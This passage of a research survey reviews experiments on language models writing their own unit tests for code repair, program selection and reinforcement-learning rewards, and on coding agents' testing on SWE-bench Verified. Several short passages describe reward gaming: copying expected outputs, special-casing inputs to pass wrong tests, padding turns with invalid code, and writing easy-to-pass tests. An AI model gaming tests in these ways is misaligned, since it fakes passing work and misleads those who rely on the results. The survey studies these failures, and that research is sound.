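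The gains are small, and the method beats the others mostly by doing less harm. The comparison also adds the values and removes the verdict at the same time, so some of the benefit may come from models leaving more programs unchanged because they aren't told that the programs failed. Still, model-written test inputs are much safer to use than model-written expected outputs, as over 90% of the inputs were valid for every model on both HumanEval and MBPP.

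### Reflexion's gain and loss

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a large gain from self-written tests. GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each problem. When a program failed, the model wrote a short account of what had gone wrong, then used that account, the failed program and the test results to try again. Its score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP.

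The paper reports how often the tests were misleading. The percentages below are shares of the programs that passed or failed, so they aren't the same as t and f.

| Python benchmark | Programs that passed but were wrong | Programs that failed but were correct |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.4 | 40 |
| MBPP | 16.3 | 59 |

Shinn and colleagues blame the MBPP result on missed bugs, which make the loop stop too early. They consider false alarms less serious, because the model may notice that the test is wrong and keep its program. But missed bugs can't push the score below where it started, because they leave wrong programs unchanged. They can only reduce the gain from repair. Only the second term in the formula, which depends on false alarms, can lower the score. Either GPT-4 broke correct programs, or the two scores came from separate runs that differed by chance.

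Chen, Tao and colleagues also criticise the HumanEval result, saying that Reflexion used the hidden tests to decide when to start a repair and the self-written tests only for feedback. If so, a wrong self-written test couldn't have caused Reflexion to break a correct program, and a user without the hidden tests wouldn't get the reported 91.0%. However, the Reflexion paper describes a loop controlled by the self-written tests. The score on MBPP also fell, which is hard to explain if hidden tests protected every correct program, unless the starting score came from another run. The HumanEval gain is therefore doubtful evidence for repair based entirely on self-written tests.

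A smaller trial measured the effects of the tests and the written reflections separately. On 50 difficult HumanEval problems translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without repair and 68% with the full method. It still solved 60% with tests but no reflections, and only 52% with reflections but no tests, because it had no signal to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. Each difference amounts to only four problems, but the drop without tests agrees with other trials in which models judged their own code. The method also needs a capable model. The much weaker StarChat-beta solved 26% of HumanEval with or without the method.

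### Choosing a program by agreement

Self-written tests can also help a system choose among several programs, without changing any of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. The method then works as follows:

1. Software runs every program on every test.
2. It puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group.
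3. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass.
4. It returns a program from the group with the highest score.

One problem asks for a function that returns true if all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, giving a score of 13,298 (61 × 218). Another 30 programs wrongly accepted a number equal to the threshold. They passed 226 tests, so selecting by tests alone would have chosen one of them, but because there were fewer of them, they scored only 6,780 (30 × 226).

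With Codex, CodeT raised the share of problems solved by the chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. When the researchers grouped programs only by their outputs and ignored the expected outputs in the tests, the HumanEval score was 55.1%. The expected outputs therefore contributed more than half of the HumanEval gain, even though many of them were wrong.

False alarms do less damage in CodeT than in a repair loop. A wrong test slightly lowers the score of the correct group, but CodeT can still choose that group, and it never rewrites a correct program. The method needs many programs and tests, although about half of the gain remained with only ten samples of one test each. CodeT can also choose only among programs the model has already written. On hard contest problems from the CodeContests benchmark, where Codex rarely wrote a correct program, the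 score rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The method assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs are unlikely to agree with one another. When a request is easy to misread, both assumptions fail. In one HumanEval problem, the function should add the first and last values of a list, but the description uses the odd notation "sum(first index value, last index value)". The programs that CodeT ranked highest added up the whole list. On 53 of the 164 problems, one of the weaker Codex models wrote a correct program, but the programs CodeT ranked highest were wrong. The researchers attribute about 80% of these failures to the model misunderstanding the description, and the rest to causes such as ambiguity and untested special cases.

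Tests from a stronger model helped weaker models choose among the programs they had written. CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, scored 47.7% on HumanEval with tests from the strongest Codex model, up from 36.7% with its own tests. As with the explanations that Olausson and colleagues borrowed from GPT-4, the weaker model had already written useful code but couldn't identify it.

Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes it as a comparison, but with at most 100 tests per problem on LiveCodeBench, where tests take more computation to write because the problems are longer. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) instead uses agreement between programs and tests to discard tests that are probably wrong. This should remove tests with isolated miscalculations, but it would keep a wrong test that matches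 a common misreading of the problem.

### Protecting what already works

Contest problems usually come with a few correct examples, which can limit the damage from a model's own tests. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, use them as what they call test anchors. The model first describes the problem, explains the supplied examples and writes six to eight further tests. Then the repair begins:

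1. The model revises its program until it passes the supplied tests. These become the first anchors.
2. The system runs the self-written tests one at a time, preferably starting with the easiest. Any test that the program passes becomes another anchor.
3. If the program fails a test, the system assumes that the program is at fault and asks for a revision. The revised program must still pass all the anchors.

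Anchors prevent a repair prompted by a wrong test from breaking behaviour that the system has already checked. The model could still satisfy the wrong test and all the anchors by adding a special case.

One weakness of the method is that a self-written test becomes an anchor whenever the program passes it, even if both are wrong. Suppose the request for the second-largest value means distinct values, but the supplied example, [4, 9, 7], has no duplicates. The model writes `sorted(xs)[-2]` and a test that expects 5 for [5, 5, 3], when the correct answer is 3. The program passes, so the test becomes an anchor. If a later test exposes the problem with duplicates, the anchor will block the correct repair.

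The model also reviews its tests before using them. Ridnik and colleagues found that asking it to write the tests out again and correct any mistakes worked better than asking it whether a test was correct. Asking it whether the code or the test was at fault often produced invented answers, which is why the loop always treats a failed test as an error in the code.

GPT-4 solved 19% of 107 CodeContests problems with five direct attempts and 44% with five runs of AlphaCodium. On a second set of 165 problems, it solved 12% and 29%, respectively. GPT-3.5 and an open DeepSeek model also improved on both sets. The benchmark has about 200 hidden tests per problem, so probably little of the improvement comes from programs that fit only the visible tests.

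However, each AlphaCodium run makes 15 to 20 calls to the model, so the comparison is between about 100 calls and 5. The system also includes many other steps, such as planning several solutions and ranking them, and the researchers didn't report results without the anchors. The results show that the whole procedure works better than a single prompt, but not how much the self-written tests or the anchors contributed.

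*TDD-Agent* (2026) allows for the possibility that a failed test is itself wrong. The model writes its tests before the program and may revise either or both after a failure. When all the tests pass, the system suggests that the model strengthen them before finishing. The model can therefore recover when a wrong test rejects correct code, which it cannot do in AlphaCodium. But it can also change a correct test to match a wrong program, so the method depends on the model being able to tell which of the two is wrong.

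### Tests that reveal a bug

A correct test is of little use for repair if the faulty program passes it. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), found a trade-off between writing correct tests and exposing errors. The model tends to have trouble predicting the correct output for inputs that expose errors.

The UTGen method trains models to do both at once, and the UTDebug repair loop uses the resulting tests. The table shows the percentage of faulty programs that Llama 3 8B had repaired after three rounds.

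| Source of tests | HumanEval+ programs | MBPP+ programs | Harder MBPP+ programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 27.2 | 16.3 | 11.8 |
| Random tests | 51.9 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| Tests from a prompted model | 51.9 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Tests from UTGen | 53.8 | 37.5 | 28.8 |

Self-written tests did much better here than in the trials by Chen, Tao and colleagues. One reason is that every program was faulty at the start (p was zero), so there were no correct programs to break. On the HumanEval+ programs, random tests did almost as well as tests from a trained model, which suggests that the bugs were easy to trigger. Test quality mattered most on the harder programs, where the repair rate was about 12 points higher with UTGen's tests than with random ones.

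*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on subtler bugs. It used 173 faulty programs that language models had written for contest problems, each of which passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. Most of the bugs were missing special cases, wrong conditions or off-by-one values, and only 8% were wrong algorithms. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to write a test that the faulty program failed and a correct one passed.

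When the models were told that the program had a bug, 86.4% of their inputs were valid on average, but only 63.8% made the faulty and correct programs give different outputs, and 61.3% also had the right expected output. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 79.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worst, with 26.0%. When the models first had to decide whether the program was faulty, the average fell to 49.9%.

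The main difficulty was therefore finding an input that exposed the bug. Once a model had found one, it nearly always predicted the output correctly. Chen, Tao and colleagues found that models had more trouble with outputs than inputs, but they checked only whether an input was valid, not whether it exposed a bug. The models in *VIBEPASS* are also much newer, and a model that can choose an input to expose a particular bug can probably already work out what the program should do with it.

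### Repair with a test of the model's own

Bansal and colleagues then had eleven of the models repair the programs under three conditions. In the first, the model was told that the program was faulty but received no test. In the second, it wrote its own test before repairing the program. In the third, it received a test from the earlier task. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed all the official tests.

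| Model | No test | Own test | Supplied test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5 | 56.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 16.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 47.6 | 41.6 | 45.9 |

Of the eleven models, all but GPT-5 mini did worse with their own test than with no test. Each model had only one run, so the small differences could be chance, but Gemini 3 Flash's loss of 14.5 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

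There were no false alarms on correct programs, so the tests must have caused these losses by making the models less likely to repair a wrong program. The value of r in the formula therefore also depends on the quality of the tests. Only about 55% of the self-written tests were correct and exposed the bug. A test that the faulty program passes, or one with the wrong expected output, points the model to the wrong part of the code.

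Only 56% of the supplied tests were both correct and exposed the bug. Their quality varied between models much as it did in the first task, so they seem to have been tests that each model had written earlier. The third column is therefore not comparable with the 2023 experiments, which used tests from the benchmark.

To remove the effect of bad tests, the researchers looked only at programs for which both the self-written and the supplied test were good. The success rate was 64.2% with the model's own test, 57.8% with the supplied one and 63.9% with no test, when the model knew only that the program had a bug. The difference between the two kinds of test was statistically significant, though it varied a lot between models. The researchers conclude that a test suits a model better if it comes from the same train of thought as the repair. But even a good self-written test brought almost no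 improvement over having no test.

That result may be due more to which programs were left in the comparison than to tests in general. If a model can twice write a test that exposes a program's bug, it has probably already identified the bug, so the test adds no new information. A test that someone else has checked could still help with bugs the model hasn't identified.

### When the tests repeat the program's mistake

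False alarms were more common in these experiments, but the tests also missed bugs. GPT-4o's tests on MBPP+ missed about a third of its wrong programs, compared with a fifth on HumanEval+. Reflexion showed a similar difference between the two benchmarks. One likely reason is that a model fills the gaps in MBPP's descriptions with the same guess in both the program and the tests.

CodeT provides more direct evidence of shared mistakes. In the threshold problem, the wrong programs passed at least eight tests that the correct ones failed, so those tests contained the same mistake as the wrong programs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a test "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but at least one of the model's programs passes. Models that wrote less accurate tests also wrote more toxic ones. The model wrote these tests without seeing any of its programs, but both came from the same reading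 of the request, so hiding the code from the test writer isn't enough to prevent shared mistakes.

A person can correct a misreading that more tests from the same model won't. CodeT cites *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Naik and colleagues, 2022) as an approach that relies on interaction with the user. In this kind of system, the model proposes a test and the user confirms or rejects it. The user only has to say whether [5, 5, 3] should give 5, without writing a test or reading any code, and either answer turns the model's guess into a correct test.

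Users have limited time, so the choice of test matters. A test like [4, 9, 7], which has no duplicates, wouldn't settle how the program should handle them. CodeT's groups could be used to find better tests by looking for an input on which two large groups of programs disagree. Users can also make mistakes, especially when the correct output takes work to calculate, so short inputs like [5, 5, 3] are best.

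## Experiments that train models on test results

Prompting a model to repair its code doesn't change the model, so the bugs it fixes on one problem don't affect how it handles the next. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate examples of good repairs. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes those that earned a high reward more likely. Test results can be used to select the examples or set the reward.

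### Training on the repair loop itself

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Meta's Llama models on the whole loop. The name stands for reinforcement learning from execution feedback. The training set had about 12,700 CodeContests problems, and each attempt at a problem went as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a program.
2. Software runs the program on the visible tests. If any fail, the model receives each failed input with the expected and actual output, or an error message, and the instruction "Give it another try."
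3. The model revises its program until it passes the visible tests or has written three programs.
4. Software runs the final program on the hidden tests as well. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. An earlier reply without valid code costs 0.2.
5. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the weights. A second network predicts the reward from the conversation so far. Replies that did better than predicted become more likely, and replies that did worse become less likely.

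The full reward for a reply a, given the conversation c, also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − β log(π(a|c) / ρ(a|c))

Here r is the reward from step 4, π is the probability of the reply under the current model, ρ is its probability under the original model, and β is 0.05.

If the reward depended only on the visible tests, a program that copied the expected outputs from the messages would get the full reward, and training would make such programs more common.

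The table gives the percentage of CodeContests test problems solved with a budget of three programs. The model either wrote three separate programs, of which the system submitted one, or used the loop.

| Model | Separate programs, before training | Loop, before training | Separate programs, after training | Loop, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

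Before training, the loop was hardly better than writing separate programs, and for the smaller model it was worse. After training, it led by 6.3 and 9.8 points. (Parts of the paper give the 70B model's final score as 38.0% instead of 40.1%.) Training helps less with a bigger budget. With 100 programs, of which the system could submit ten, it raised the 70B model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes a model's programs less varied, which matters more when it writes many.

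Only part of the improvement comes from better repair. When the researchers trained the 70B model to write single programs without feedback, its score in the loop still rose from 27.5% to 32.9%, a little under half of the full gain. On HumanEval+, the loop's lead over separate programs was 1.8 points both before and after training, so on that benchmark the trained 70B model wrote better programs but made no better use of feedback.

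### Do the trained models read the messages?

To find out, Gehring and colleagues showed the trained models test results from a different problem, which they got by running a faulty program for that problem on its tests. The loop still stopped when the model's own program passed the visible tests for the problem it was solving.

With messages about other problems, repairs succeeded much less often, and the loss in pass@1 grew as the researchers allowed more turns. Pass@10 fell only slightly. The researchers infer that a model given useless messages writes a series of different programs instead, one of which may be right. Before training, the models had often resubmitted the same program, so part of what they learned was to try something else. The control may exaggerate the value of real messages, because a message about another problem can mislead the model in a way that an empty message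 would not.

Another experiment withheld the messages during training. The 8B model was told only to try again, and it reached 10.9% instead of 16.0%. But this run also dropped the rule that ends the loop when the visible tests pass, so the model always had to write three programs and could replace a correct one with a wrong one. The missing messages may therefore not account for the whole difference.

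### Learning from examples of repairs

Supervised training is simpler, but it did little for these Llama models. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful runs by the 70B model and trained it to imitate the final programs. Its test score went from 27.5% to 27.2%. A version that Meta hadn't yet tuned to follow instructions improved from 5.8%, with worked examples in the prompt, to 10.9% after training. Imitation may mostly help models that can barely repair code beforehand.

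*CYCLE* (Ding, Min and colleagues, 2024) studied models with between 350 million and 3 billion parameters. When asked to repair a failed HumanEval program, CodeGen returned an exact copy in 42.2% of cases and StarCoder in 64.8%. The researchers built training examples from the problem, a program the model had got wrong and the test output, with a correct program as the target. The training uses no explanations or reward. Because a failed program usually shares most of its text with the correct one, a model can do well in training by copying, so the method hides a random 5% of the failed program. This helped only slightly, with one more HumanEval problem solved.

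After training, four rounds of repair raised the 3B model's score on a cleaned-up MBPP from 36.3% to 51.3%. A model trained on the same correct programs, but without the failures, went from 35.8% to 40.8%. The smallest model also seems to have learned to use the test output. Its HumanEval score after repair was 20.7% with the output and 15.9% without it, whereas the untrained model did slightly better without it.

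The same tests supplied the feedback and the grade, and the results are less impressive when repair is compared with sampling an equal number of programs. With one program and four repairs, the smallest trained model solved 20.7% of HumanEval, 32.6% of MBPP and 8.7% of APPS. With five separate programs, it solved 18.9%, 32.1% and 9.1%. Training had brought repair roughly level with sampling. Van der Vleuten (2023) reached a similar conclusion about another small model in *Dr. Boot*. Training on repair made that model better at writing programs in one attempt, but repairing programs was probably no better than sampling the same number.

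### Rewarding the explanation

CYCLE trains only on code, and RLEF rewards only the final result. RLEF also gives every word in a reply the same credit, so if the model writes a wrong diagnosis before a program that passes, training makes both more likely.

*LEDEX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues), a 2024 conference paper, treats the explanation separately. An earlier method, described in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), relied on people to write feedback on failed programs. Jiang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 write an explanation and a repair for each failed program. They kept the pair only if the repair passed all the tests, which left 13,735 pairs for supervised training.

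Reinforcement learning followed, with one reward for the code and another for the explanation. The code reward combines the share of tests passed with similarity to known correct repairs. The explanation reward is

R(e) = (50·S(e) − 35) / 3

where S(e) measures how similar the explanation is, on average, to explanations that preceded correct repairs of the same program. A similarity of 0.7 earns nothing, 1.0 earns 5 and 0.4 costs 5.

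No part of this training method checks whether the explanation is true. GPT-3.5 may have repaired a program correctly after misdiagnosing it, and two explanations can use nearly the same words while describing opposite errors. The reward still gives some credit for a good diagnosis followed by a poor repair, which a reward based only on the code cannot do.

The table shows the percentage of failed programs that each model repaired in one attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

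| Model and request | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15B, repair only | 6.9 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| StarCoder 15B, explain and repair | 6.4 | 16.6 | 17.6 |
| CodeLlama 13B, repair only | 11.6 | 19.0 | 22.6 |
| CodeLlama 13B, explain and repair | 12.0 | 20.1 | 23.5 |

Most of the gain came from the supervised examples. Asking for an explanation first added less than a point to the final scores, a similarly small effect to the one in the prompting experiments once a model had test results. The explanations improved more clearly. Developers rated StarCoder's at 1.73 out of 5 before training, 2.60 after supervised training and 2.76 after reinforcement learning, compared with 3.21 for GPT-3.5's. The increase after reinforcement learning is small for a sample of 50 problems, and it can't be credited to the explanation reward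 alone because the code reward was introduced at the same time.

Jiang and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama produce its own training pairs. Supervised training on these pairs raised its pass rate on MBPP and HumanEval by up to 8.3 points, compared with about 14 when the pairs came from GPT-3.5. A model can therefore learn from its own successful repairs, but some of LeDex's gain comes from learning from a stronger model.

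### Training the test writer

All these methods need supplied tests. A model trained to write good tests could provide more of them, but then something has to score the tests. UTGen took its expected outputs from reference programs, which are expensive to collect. CURE, the method Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, does without them. One model learns both jobs:

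1. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests.
2. Software runs every program on every test, and also on a set of supplied tests.
3. Each program earns a reward for the number of supplied tests it passes. If it passes them all, the method counts it as correct.
4. A written test that accepts all the correct programs earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A written test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.

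Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts those 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones scores 7. A test that rejects one correct program and accepts 3 wrong ones scores −3. A test that accepts all 16 or rejects all 16 scores zero.

The scoring rule comes from a calculation about choosing the program that passes the most written tests. Let p be the share of written tests that are correct, u the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and v the chance that it passes a wrong test. Assuming that correct programs always fail wrong tests, a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one on average if

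μ = p(1 − u) − (1 − p)v > 0

Adding tests makes the right choice more likely when μ is positive and the wrong choice more likely when μ is negative. If 40% of the tests are correct, u is 50% and v is 10%, then μ is 0.14, so a set of tests can be useful even when most of them are wrong. If v rises to 40%, μ falls to −0.04. A high v means that wrong programs often pass wrong tests, which happens when the same misreading produces both.

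After two Qwen2.5 models were trained on 4,500 problems, the share of their tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points on average. The accuracy of the programs they wrote rose by 5.3 points, and the accuracy of the programs chosen using their tests rose by 9.0 points. On contest problems from the Codeforces website, the share of the 14B model's tests that were correct rose from 20.7% to 82.3%.

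### How coder and tester can share a mistake

The supplied tests are CURE's only outside check. If the requester wants the second-largest distinct value but no supplied test contains a duplicate, all the programs that CURE counts as correct might use `sorted(xs)[-2]`. For the input [5, 5, 3], these programs return 5, but the right answer is 3. A generated test that expects 5 would accept them all and earn points for any broken program it rejects, while a test that expects 3 would reject them and could never earn a positive score. Training would therefore teach the model to write tests that share the misreading, and using those tests as a reward would teach the misreading to the next model.

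Variety among the accepted programs offers some protection. If just one of them used `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, each test would reject a program counted as correct, so neither test could earn points.

Some methods rely even less on outside evidence that the code is correct. *VERSE* has a model write its own instructions and checks, then ranks the results for further training by whether they run successfully and agree with one another. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, describes a method called DSTC that trains a model on preferences between programs, using only code and tests the model wrote itself. VERSE reports an average improvement of 7.6%, so agreement seems to be a useful signal overall, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the programs and checks share.

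Two later methods, *Code-A1* (2026) and UTRL, which is described in *RM-RF* (2026), train separate code and test models as adversaries. In UTRL, the test model learns to catch the code model's bugs, and the code model learns to pass the tests. According to *RM-RF*, a small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. Adversarial training removes the incentive to agree on easy tests, but it gives the test model an incentive to demand wrong answers, since that is the surest way to make the code model fail. These methods therefore still need a check that a correct program could pass the tests.

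### A placebo for training

A model that improves after training on error messages may have learned from their content, but it may also have picked up the format or just benefited from more practice. İşcan tested this in *Form, Not Content?* (July 2026) with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 40 difficult tasks. The paper reports results for learning through prompts and through weights, with four programs per task under each treatment.

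In the prompt experiment, a controller learned during the run which errors mattered and which repair instruction to give. It was compared with the same controller without further learning, a prompt with the error facts replaced by empty text in the same layout, and a prompt with facts from a different task. In the weight experiment, İşcan trained a small add-on to the model using 1,964 examples of failed programs and their errors, and a placebo add-on using the same examples with the errors shuffled between tasks.

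| Treatment | Tasks with a program that passed the visible tests, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Prompt, learning controller | 10 |
| Prompt, controller without further learning | 7 |
| Prompt, empty error text | 12 |
| Prompt, another task's errors | 8 |
| Weights, real errors | 8 |
| Weights, shuffled errors | 10 |
| Weights, no add-on | 8 |

The placebo did better both times, but by only two tasks, which chance could easily explain. İşcan designed the trial to detect differences of about three to five tasks and says it doesn't show that the treatments are equivalent. İşcan never ran the hidden tests, because the plan reserved them for a treatment that beat its placebo.

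This is compatible with RLEF, which trained much larger models on thousands of problems and rewarded them for success, while İşcan's add-on learned to imitate fewer than 2,000 examples. The controls also differ. Gehring and colleagues swapped the messages after training, which shows that their models had come to depend on the messages' content. İşcan shuffled the errors during training, which tests whether the improvement depended on the right errors. RLEF has no such run for its 70B model, and its run without messages covers only the 8B model.

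### When a faulty test sets the reward

A wrong test in a repair loop can damage the program being repaired. When a wrong test is used to reward the model during training, it changes how the model approaches later problems, including those with correct tests.

Random errors do less harm here than one might expect. If the tests again reject a share t of wrong programs and f of correct ones, then with rewards of 1 and −1, correct programs earn on average

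(1 − 2f) − (1 − 2t) = 2(t − f)

more than wrong ones. Perfect tests give a difference of 2. The earlier example, with t at 90% and f at 40%, gives 1, so tests that can harm a repair loop may still favour correct code as a reward. The signal can become very faint, however. GPT-4o's own tests for medium LiveCodeBench problems would give a difference of only 0.24.

One result from CURE is consistent with this calculation. Wang and colleagues used a trained 4B model to write tests and rewarded a 14B model for passing them. The 14B model improved about as much as it did with supplied tests, even though only 72% of the 4B model's tests on CodeContests were correct. The reward counted the tests passed, so one bad test made little difference. RLEF's reward is all or nothing, so a single wrong expected output among fifty gives every correct program −1. The CURE experiment still depended on human-made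 tests, because the 4B model had been trained with them.

Errors that always favour the same behaviour are more dangerous, and their effect depends on whether the model can see the test. If a hidden test requires an impossible answer, every program fails and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. If the test is visible, the error message shows the model the required answer. Under RLEF's rule, a program then has to pass the wrong test to earn any reward, and one way to do so is to add a special case for that input. When tests miss a bug, the faulty program earns full reward without any such workaround. Training then makes the model more likely to write similar programs, whereas a repair loop would only leave the faulty one unchanged.

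Van der Vleuten found faulty example tests in the APPS training set and warned that many repair and reinforcement learning methods rely on them. He did not measure what models had learned from the defects.

Models did change their behaviour in two experiments, though both involved an incomplete reward and not a wrong expected output. In early RLEF trials, only the last program counted, and models could start to fill their earlier turns with invalid code. The researchers added the penalty of 0.2 to stop this. CURE tried a simpler reward that gave a test one point for accepting all the correct programs and nothing for rejecting wrong ones. The model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, because those tests earned the point. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of its correct tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward, and 14.7% of its wrong tests, compared with 9.1%.

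## Observations of coding agents working in whole repositories

A coding agent can read files, run commands and edit code for itself. It usually works in a repository, the collection of code, tests and past changes that makes up a software project. Suppose a league's website shows the wrong runner-up score when two players tie for first, and someone reports this as an issue. An agent's run might go as follows:

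1. It reads the issue and searches the repository for the code that picks the second-largest score.
2. It runs the existing tests. One of them may already expect 5 for [5, 5, 3], which would show that the developers count duplicates separately.
3. It writes a short script that prints what the function returns for a few lists, or a new test with an expected output.
4. It edits the function and any other files that depend on it, then runs the tests again.
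5. It repeats these steps until it judges the work finished, then submits its changes as a patch.

In the experiments on short problems, researchers decided what feedback the model saw and when the loop stopped. An agent working in a whole repository largely decides both. Researchers can therefore observe how much it tests without being told to, what resources the testing uses, and whether the result meets requirements that the tests don't cover. But an agent may test more when it finds an issue difficult, so comparing runs with and without tests can mix the effect of testing with the difficulty of the issue.

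### A score of 97% on SWE-bench Verified

*SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% for early systems to 79.2% by December 2025. By September 2026, the best score had reached 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Claude Opus 5 achieved that score on the 500 tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and $1.29 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took four minutes and $0.10. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

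All three models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program that gives the model only a command line. The scores are strong evidence that current models can, without elaborate tools, navigate an unfamiliar codebase and write a patch that passes the project's tests. Progress was greatest on the longer tasks. On the 42 tasks that should take a developer one to four hours, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 40% and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%. But 455 of the 500 tasks should take under an hour, and only three should take more than four hours.

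The score is a less reliable measure of correct patches because audits have found many faulty tests in the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels "Flawed". Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 of the roughly 75 whose tests OpenAI's reviewers had judged too strict. It may have guessed the developers' unstated choices correctly or known the original fixes from its training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with the `edit_only` parameter. The total score also doesn't measure how much the model's own testing contributed.

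### How often agents write tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,000 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, one by each of six models on each task. All the models used mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt advises them to "test edge cases" but lets them decide whether and how to test.

The table shows how often each model created at least one new test file. The last two columns are averages over only the runs in which it did. An assertion is a line that checks a condition and reports a failure if the condition is false. A printed value is one the agent displays so that it can read it.

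| Model | Issues resolved (%) | Runs with a new test file (%) | Assertions per run | Printed values per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 62.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4 | 97.6 | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0 | 98.6 | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0 | 88.4 | 3.5 | 17.4 |

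GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still came close to the top score, while the three models that wrote test files most often had the lowest scores. GPT-5.2 may still have tested its patches, because the count includes only new Python files with names that mark them as tests. It leaves out the project's existing tests and quick checks typed at the command line. The six models also differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show how writing tests affects the score.

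Comparing each model's successes with its own failures removes the differences between models, but the results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 84.9% of the runs that resolved the issue and 79.7% of those that didn't, and DeepSeek in 92.3% and 82.5%. When agents had written test files, however, they ran them more often on the issues they failed to resolve, at 6.5 times per run compared with 4.8 on those they resolved. This is more likely because an agent keeps running its tests when the issue is hard and its patch isn't working than because running tests does harm.

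Agents also spread their test writing over more of the run when they failed, with 43% of the run passing between the first test file and the last, compared with 38% when they succeeded. On average, they wrote the first test file about 40% of the way through, after exploring the code.

### Printed values and expected outputs

Across the five models that regularly wrote test files, prints outnumbered assertions by about five to one (44,196 to 8,796). For each model, 70% to 78% of prints showed a concrete value, such as a function's result or a step in a calculation. Much of this apparent testing is therefore closer to inspecting a program while it runs.

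`print(result)` needs no expected output, so it can't flag correct code as wrong. In Chen, Tao and colleagues' experiments, the feedback that worked best gave variable values without a pass-or-fail verdict, and the agents seem to have settled on something similar without being told to. But a printed value only helps if the model recognises that the value is wrong.

Over half of each model's assertions checked for one exact value, so they could fail on correct code if the agent got that value wrong. Between 3.5% and 9.2% accepted a range, an approximate value or an expected error. Chen, Peng and colleagues counted the print statements and assertions but did not trace which ones led an agent to change its patch, so the study can't show which kind was more useful.

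### Telling agents to write more tests, or fewer

To better isolate the effect of writing tests, the researchers changed the prompt. They told two models that had room to write more test files to create at least one per task, and told two that almost always wrote them not to create any. They compared each new run with the same model's earlier run on the same issue.

| Model and instruction | Runs that changed as intended (%) | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after | Input tokens | Output tokens |
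|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2 | 359 | 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8 | 371 | 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no new tests | 68.0 | 317 | 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no new tests | 74.6 | 300 | 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

Gemini added tests on 184 of the 190 issues for which it had not already written them. Those 184 are only 36.8% of all the issues because the model had already written tests for 62%.

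The effect on resource use is clear for three of the models. GPT-5.2 used more tokens and solved no more issues. Kimi used about half as many input tokens without new test files, because it made 35% fewer calls and each call was shorter. Gemini's small changes in resource use could be due to chance.

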